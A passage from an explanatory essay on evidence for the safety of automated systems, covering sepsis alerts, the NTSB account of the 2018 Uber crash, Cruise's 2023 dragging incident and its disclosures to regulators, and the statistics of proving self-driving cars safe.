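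SCREEN's alert used qSOFA, a simple checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, rather than a learned model. The trial is therefore good evidence that prompting staff to look for sepsis can save lives, but it does not show that machine learning does this better than a checklist.

Studies of learned models are mostly weaker. Boussina and colleagues compared 705 days before the COMPOSER alert was introduced with 145 days after. The death rate among sepsis patients was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. The researchers estimated that it would have been 11.4% in the later period without the alert, a difference of 22 lives. More than half of that estimated benefit therefore depends on a statistical forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

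Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of Epic's original model in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%, but they consider the study highly prone to bias. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment improves. A small randomised test of the Epic score at one hospital avoided this problem. Boussina and colleagues report that patients in its alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital.

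*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of various alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 29%. The two large validations of the revised Epic model in 2026 provide no comparable figure. Neither was designed to measure the model's effect on deaths, and both teams call for studies that do.

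## The Uber and Cruise crashes: failures that could not be undone

A nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert may still have hours to change her mind. A self-driving car's software, or a person watching the car, usually has only a few seconds to correct an error. After that nobody can undo the injury, but the company can still find the fault, repair it and tell the authorities what happened, so that nobody else gets hurt in the same way. The software and the person watching the car both failed when an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco, and the company's response failed as well.

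### Five seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when the Uber car hit her. The road was dry and lit but had no crosswalk there. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

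The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
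| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
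| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | into the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact. It never labelled her a pedestrian, but a wrong label alone might not have been fatal, since a car should avoid bicycles too. The bigger problem was how the software predicted her path.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for objects of that type. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and it gave anything labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. Two positions a second apart would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the label seldom lasted that long. When it did last for a moment, the software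 predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane in the same direction as the car.

The imaginary car that is right 99.99% of the time could correct most of its errors by checking again a second later. Uber's software also checked again many times, but whenever it changed the label, it discarded the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

People crossing away from a crosswalk were not rare either. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, whom their training covered. Yet the goals the software could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian and measured their movement.

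### Stopping distance and the one-second delay

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a crash would take hard braking. During that second the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver would take over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

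The cost of a delay is distance:

**stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)**

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, it could therefore stop in about 70 feet. A one-second delay nearly doubles this to 135 feet.

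Uber's software braked less hard than that. It had a limit of 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The limits lengthen the stopping distance considerably, even if the brakes themselves respond instantly:

| Braking from 44 mph | No delay | One-second delay |
|---|---|---|
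| Hardest the car and road allowed (0.92 g) | 70 feet | 135 feet |
| Uber's limit (0.71 g), at full strength immediately | 91 feet | 155 feet |
| Uber's limit, with the gradual build-up | 134 feet | 198 feet |

Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 70 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began and about ten feet from her when the one-second delay ended. Braking as hard as possible at the start of the delay might just have stopped the car in time. If Uber had removed only the delay and the braking had still built up gradually, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

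The car lost more time to the wrong predictions than to the delay. The longest stopping distance in the table, 198 feet, is well short of both the 350 feet at which radar first detected her and the 243 feet that remained 3.9 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly at either point, it could have stopped the car within its own limits.

The Volvo also had a factory system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In simulations by Volvo, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car could be enough to avoid hitting her, because it gave her time to walk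 clear. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

### The driver who was supposed to catch the error

With the car's factory-fitted automatic braking off and Uber's braking delayed, preventing the crash depended on the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

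The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. She appears in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility much better than in the video. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet.

The investigation named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Putting the driver first is debatable, because the same investigation found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. They are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, a problem known as automation complacency. Two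 factors in the formula for expected harm therefore move in opposite directions. As the software makes fewer errors, a safety driver becomes more likely to miss each one, and may be least reliable when the car is almost good enough to drive without one.

Uber had made this worse. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then had the driver do both jobs, using a simpler tablet for the notes, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, had two people in each car. Uber's managers could have watched recordings from a camera pointed at the driver, but they rarely did. They knew phones were a problem, because they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban in less than a year and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's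 recordings.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Someone in that job might have noticed how much the safeguards relied on one another. A braking delay is tolerable if the driver is alert, but Uber cut the crew from two people to one and seldom checked whether the remaining driver was watching.

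Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The same car could stop from that speed in about 23 feet. Uber's engineers had removed the braking delay, allowed the car to brake even when this would only make a crash less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it considered that a pedestrian might intend to cross mid-block. Uber resolved the conflict that had led it to disable the factory system by changing its radars' frequency, so the system could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

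Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though only at the new, lower speeds. It also ran a simulation in which the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation shows that the engineers had fixed the known faults, but it is weak evidence about crashes they had not yet seen.

### The robotaxi that moved again

In 2022, Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. The fullest account of its crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators. The lawyers drew on a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and on police and company records.

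At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had walked into a crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi steered right and braked hard, but it hit her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi then started moving again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

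When it released the lawyers' report, Cruise said the car had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over out of traffic, as programmed, although the woman was underneath. Quinn Emanuel reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped when it detected interference with a tyre, because it might otherwise have kept looking for a safe place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

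Cruise's human backup was a team in Arizona that could see what the car was doing and speak through it. One member later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise told regulators that the team's input came only after the final stop. A car going 7 mph covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so a person in another state had almost no time to understand the situation and prevent the dragging. The team helped afterwards, when firefighters and police asked it to make sure the car stayed still.

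### Why a car has no fallback that is always safe

California requires a driverless car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state it enters when its driving system fails. Usually this means stopping or pulling over. A dead man's switch can stop a train safely because the train is on rails and signals keep other trains away. A car that stops in its lane may cause a rear-end crash or block an ambulance, and many stopped cars can block whole junctions, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a San Francisco power cut in 2025. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving after its driving system has failed.

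Software has to understand what is around the car to choose between them, and it often has to choose just after it has got this wrong. The fallback is then a weak safeguard, because it depends on the same judgement that has just failed. Cruise's software misclassified the collision and then used that classification to choose its next move.

The decision rule used above for sepsis alerts suggests a better default. If dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as temporarily blocking a lane, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, and a stopped car might do much more harm on a motorway. But right after a collision with a pedestrian on a city street, the chance that somebody is underneath could hardly be below 0.1% unless the sensors clearly showed the person somewhere else.

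Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". By Cruise's count, it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Although the sequence of events was unusual, it is fairly common for a pedestrian hit by a car to end up under it, so engineers could have planned for that without foreseeing the Nissan.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a quick fix. The failure was correlated, meaning that every car running the same software had the same fault. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the fleet's overall record did not justify a shutdown. The decision had some merit, because the situation arose so rarely that another such injury in the following weeks was unlikely. But it was much harder to defend when some of the regulators who could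 have overruled it did not know that the car had dragged anyone.

### What the regulators heard

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise director posted a message to colleagues saying that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including some who would brief officials, learned of the dragging before that day's meetings. Their plan was to play a 45-second video that showed it, let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel pieced together what each audience learned:

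| Audience | What happened on 3 October | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Video failed during the meeting; nobody mentioned the dragging | Received the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise says it played the full video; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Received the full video on 13 October |
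| CPUC | Heard about the crash by phone, but not about the dragging | Received the full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Watched the full video several times and asked about the movement | None needed |
| Press | Saw a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October |

The city officials noticed the second movement at once, as did two Cruise employees who were seeing the video for the first time. Viewers could therefore learn of the dragging if the video played properly, but Cruise had made this important safety disclosure depend on a director's home internet connection. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its reports to NHTSA on 3 and 10 October, although US rules require a description of events before, during and after a crash. It had left these reports largely to a paralegal, who said he had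 not known about the dragging when he wrote the first one. Cruise mentioned it only in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged a fuller account.

Early news reports had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. Their complaint was legitimate, since the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. But Cruise kept telling reporters that its car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, even after senior communications staff knew it had moved again.

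Whether Cruise meant to deceive its regulators is less clear. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. In support of this, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city's transport agency, which it regarded as an adversary. But notes from a meeting before the NHTSA briefing describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and employees said they had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV did not ask about it. The CPUC, however, alleged that Cruise had tried to conceal the movement for more than two weeks, according to Fortune (2023).

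The lawyers' report has limits as evidence. Cruise and GM had hired the firm, which interviewed no regulators and could not reach some former employees. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the lawyers' report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Cruise's later admission also casts doubt on the milder reading. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

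In a commentary on the lawyers' report, Luu argues that behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. That may well be true, and would help explain why so many people at Cruise saw nothing wrong with waiting for questions. Customers lose little when a shopping site says hardly anything about a bug, but a regulator has to decide whether driverless cars can stay on the road, often using information that only the company has. The regulator needed Cruise to tell it about the dragging, and the lawyers concluded that the company's approach showed "a basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know", as Fortune (2024) reported.

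### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of the rest of the fleet, and that Cruise had made that safety harder to judge by failing to disclose the second movement. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. It then recalled all 950 vehicles for a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the October collision.

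Cruise replaced much of its senior management and laid off many employees. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports.

Cruise resumed some driving with people behind the wheel but never restarted its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash was not the only cause, and a company losing so much money might have closed anyway. But the suspension, which the DMV based partly on what Cruise had failed to disclose, kept Cruise's driverless service off the road for more than a year while Waymo's fleet was growing. Because the service never returned,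 the software update meant to keep a car still when a person is underneath was never tested in that situation on a driverless fleet in public traffic.

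## How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Cruise's managers kept their robotaxis running after the San Francisco crash because of the fleet's record over more than five million miles. That record is very weak evidence of how often the cars would kill someone. American drivers cause roughly one death per 90 million miles, or about 0.06 deaths in five million. Even a fleet ten times as deadly would more likely than not have driven five million miles without killing anyone.

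In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record could show how safe it was. *Driving to Safety* uses standard statistics and a simple model in which every mile carries the same small risk, whatever happened in the miles before it.

### Driving without a death

Let r be the death rate per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing if a car with a rate of r or worse would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. For a confidence level C, that chance should be no more than 1 − C:

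(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r). When r is tiny, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

**n = −ln(1 − C) / r**

In 2013, the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109, where −ln(0.05) is about 3.00). That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

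95% confidence means that a car no better than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the test takes only 64 million miles.

Cars that are safer than human drivers could also fail the test. Human drivers cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet with half their death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. A fleet with a tenth of their death rate would pass about 74% of the time.

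### Why a precise estimate takes billions of miles

A clean record only puts a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, researchers have to count deaths, and small counts are unreliable. If a fleet expects x deaths, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about √x. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 × √x on either side, which as a share of the count is 1.96 / √x. For an estimate within 20%, the fleet therefore needs

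x = (1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

Proving that a car is somewhat better than people takes even longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = r_car × [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (r_human − r_car) ]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The result is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99, a gap of 25 when chance alone moves the count by about 10. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but then the test would miss the improvement half the time. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and an improvement of 5% would take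 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock also did the calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
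| Show that a car 20% better than people is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that RAND was asking whether a car is safe enough to allow in large numbers, not whether cars already on the road in large numbers have proved safe. Jones's arithmetic is correct, and it matters for judging a fleet already in service, as Waymo's now is. But a larger fleet only shortens the time needed and doesn't reduce the miles or the 96 deaths.

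### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation had this problem long before cars did. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024), aircraft should fail less than once in 10 million flight hours, and each key component less than once in a billion. By RAND's formula, showing the component rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop.

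For parts that wear out, engineers can show that a system's failure rate is very low by multiplying the rates of its independent parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup pump does too, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing can establish the rate for each pump. But software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, so two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment.

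Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They considered two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, but these still require too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. No experiment can justify that hope at such low rates, because showing that two versions almost never fail together takes about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

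The same year, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which treats confidence as a degree of belief to be updated on evidence. According to Strigini's summary of the result for airliners, flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already claimed, and the engineers' other evidence did not make a claim of one accident in a billion hours plausible either.

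Suppose we start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and treat all values as equally likely. If the program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t / (t + t), or one half. After 10,000 hours without a failure, for example, there would be only a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one.

Regulators certified such aircraft anyway. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain certified the Airbus A320, which made airliners depend on flight-critical software, even though the head of avionics at the Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify that software. One failure in a billion hours is therefore better understood as a design target than a measured rate. Most large airliners have since had few accidents, but Strigini points out that a regulator certifying a new type has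 to judge whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the defects.

### Three sensing systems and a majority vote

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed the target of one death per billion hours of driving. They put the human rate at one death per million hours and assumed that society would accept machines only if they were 1,000 times safer. They based this assumption on the reliability of airbags and aircraft, not on a study of what people accept. Their human rate is rounded up. At 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one per 3 million hours, so the target would be roughly 330 times better than human drivers.

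A billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles. Driving that far without a death would not prove that a car meets the target, because a car that exactly met it would have a 37% chance of that result, and a somewhat worse car would still have a fair chance. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 90 billion miles without a death.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to avoid the need for so many test miles by splitting the problem into planning and perception. They wrote mathematical rules for the planning software, such as how much distance to keep and when to brake, and proved that a car following them would not cause a crash if it perceived its surroundings correctly. For perception, they proposed three sensing systems based on different technologies. Each system judges whether the situation is dangerous and the car follows the majority, so it misses a danger only if at least two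 systems miss it at once.

Let p be the chance that one system misses a danger in an hour of driving. If the systems fail independently, the chance that a given pair both miss is p². To allow for some dependence, the Mobileye researchers introduced a factor c:

P(A and B both miss) ≤ c × P(A misses) × P(B misses)

With three possible pairs, the chance that the majority misses a danger is at most

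**3cp²**

Suppose each system misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, so p = 10⁻⁵. If c = 1, the bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, comfortably better than one in a billion. Each system can be tested separately on data from the order of 100,000 hours, about 3 million miles, instead of a billion hours. If c = 100, the same three systems give a bound 100 times higher:

| c | When one system misses, another also misses at most | Bound on majority misses per hour | Compared with the target |
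|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3 times |
| 3.3 | 1 time in 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ | equal |
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 times |

A backup that catches 999 of every 1,000 dangers the other system misses isn't nearly good enough here. To meet the target with c = 100, each system could miss a danger no more than once in about 550,000 hours. The margin is even smaller when the car also has to avoid detecting "ghosts", nonexistent dangers that may make it brake hard in front of other traffic. The paper's bound for both kinds of error is 6cp², so c can be no higher than about 1.7.

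They argue that c is low because the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but may react to harmless metal objects, while a camera is less likely to react to them but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss things and lidar detect things that aren't there. The car would also slow down in bad conditions, which would make a sudden stop less dangerous.

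These are sensible reasons to expect some independence, but they don't show that c is below 3.3. To measure c, engineers would have to collect cases in which one system missed a danger and check whether the other missed it too. Just to rule out c = 100, they would need about 3,000 such cases, with the other system catching the danger every time. At one miss per 100,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, or 9 billion miles. Ruling out anything above 3.3 would take about 270 billion miles. Butler and Finelli described the same obstacle for separately written programs.

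Separate sensors also protect only against perception errors. In the Uber crash, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in time, but the software predicted her path wrongly. Mobileye relies on its planning rules to handle such cases, so those rules have to cover whatever a pedestrian might do.

### Counting crashes and near misses

The simplest way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, argued that crashes might be the better measure, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from killing people. From RAND's graph, he read that about one million crash-free miles would be enough, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year.

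Counting reported injuries instead of deaths reduces every distance in RAND's table by a factor of about 70, and counting reported crashes reduces it by about 170. These shorter distances are enough to compare injury or crash rates. Whether they are also enough to compare death rates depends on whether a driverless car's crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers. A car that rarely hits anything but fails badly in unusual situations could have half as many crashes as human drivers and, if each were three times as likely to kill, cause 50% more deaths. A car that is much better at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so a good crash record should still raise confidence, but nobody can say by how much until there are enough deaths to check.

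The human crash rate is also uncertain. RAND gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimates the total at 382, because many minor crashes go unreported. A company that reported every crash could appear to have twice the human crash rate even if its true rate were the same.

Near misses are even more common. Test fleets record disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep this number low by testing on easy roads, and that the relation between near misses and crashes probably doesn't hold in rare, difficult cases. Disengagements help engineers find faults, but their ratio to deaths is unknown, so we can't use them to reduce the 275 million miles by any definite amount.

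### Evidence from before the road test

RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. Engineers know more, including how they designed the car and how it performed in simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian method for combining such knowledge with road tests.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the company to state, before road testing, how confident it is that it has met some engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that one statement, and the method uses the set least favourable to the company's claim.

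Let θ be the company's confidence, ε the goal and p now the human death rate. After a clean record, the least favourable case puts a probability of θ on a death rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above p. Every mile without a death then favours the safer possibility slightly, and n miles multiply the odds in its favour by about e^((p − ε)n). To reach 95% confidence, the odds have to rise from θ / (1 − θ) to 19 to 1, so

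**n = ln[ 19 × (1 − θ) / θ ] / (p − ε)**

| Confidence before road testing | Starting odds | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the distances for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula. Strong enough prior evidence makes road testing unnecessary, but a sceptic needs more miles than RAND's 275 million. Someone who thinks the car has an even chance of meeting the goal needs almost exactly RAND's number.

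The saving also disappears if the cars kill people. Suppose they have killed 43, about the number to expect in RAND's 5-billion-mile test. A company with a starting confidence of 90% would then need 79 billion miles to show that its cars' death rate is at least 20% below that of human drivers. Its prior evidence supported only the claim that its cars were 100 times safer, and 43 deaths are hard to reconcile with that claim unless the cars have driven an enormous distance.

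The argument therefore depends on whether a company can justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That would be good evidence for a machine that is always safe when it stops, but it is weaker for a car, because stopping a car is not always safe.

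Simulation could also raise the starting confidence, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt this works for very low failure rates. A simulator may predict crashes accurately for one version of the driving software but miss crashes caused when the next version makes a rare, strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, because nobody modelled how people would react to it.

### New software and unfamiliar roads

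All these distances assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025), an engineer who has written books on the safety of automated vehicles, objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of the same mailing-list discussion, that companies update their software perhaps every week. Each update, he argued, may invalidate the previous experience. If each weekly update reset the count to zero, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night to cover 275 million miles before the next update.

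That is too strict for most updates, which leave most of the software unchanged and often correct a known fault. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to estimate how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one. For the car that reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no further miles if the company is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the company is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if the company is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the company's 90% confidence in meeting its goal applied only to the old version.

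By the same formula, a company that is 99.9% sure would need only about 2 million miles, which the fleet of 100 cars could drive in about five weeks. But if each weekly update has an independent 1% chance of making the car more dangerous, there is only about a 59% chance that none of a year's updates will.

Moving a car to a new city raises the same question as installing new software, and Zhao and colleagues use the same figures for both. Even within one city, miles on empty roads reveal little about how a car handles crowded ones. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how often each kind of situation occurs, but Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe this for driving. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the car's failure rate in service.

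Strigini accepts that the assumption that conditions stay the same is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage is too small to support its claim when every mile is counted, it is certainly too small if some miles have to be excluded.

The human death rate also varies with place and time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles became safer. If people driving on the same streets as the robotaxis have only half the national death rate, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk conditions.

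## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, so they have not passed that test. It does have enough miles to compare its less severe crashes with those of human drivers fairly precisely. Most of the remaining argument is about which human drivers to compare it with.

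### How Waymo built its human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed source, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared Waymo's crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. They calculated the benchmark from police records and state mileage figures. They looked at three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag going off, and a suspected serious injury or death.

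The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which is the right comparison because Waymo's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's record with human crashes per mile would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

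Human drivers also crash more often in dense parts of a city, so the researchers weighted the benchmark by where Waymo's cars drive:

**benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)**

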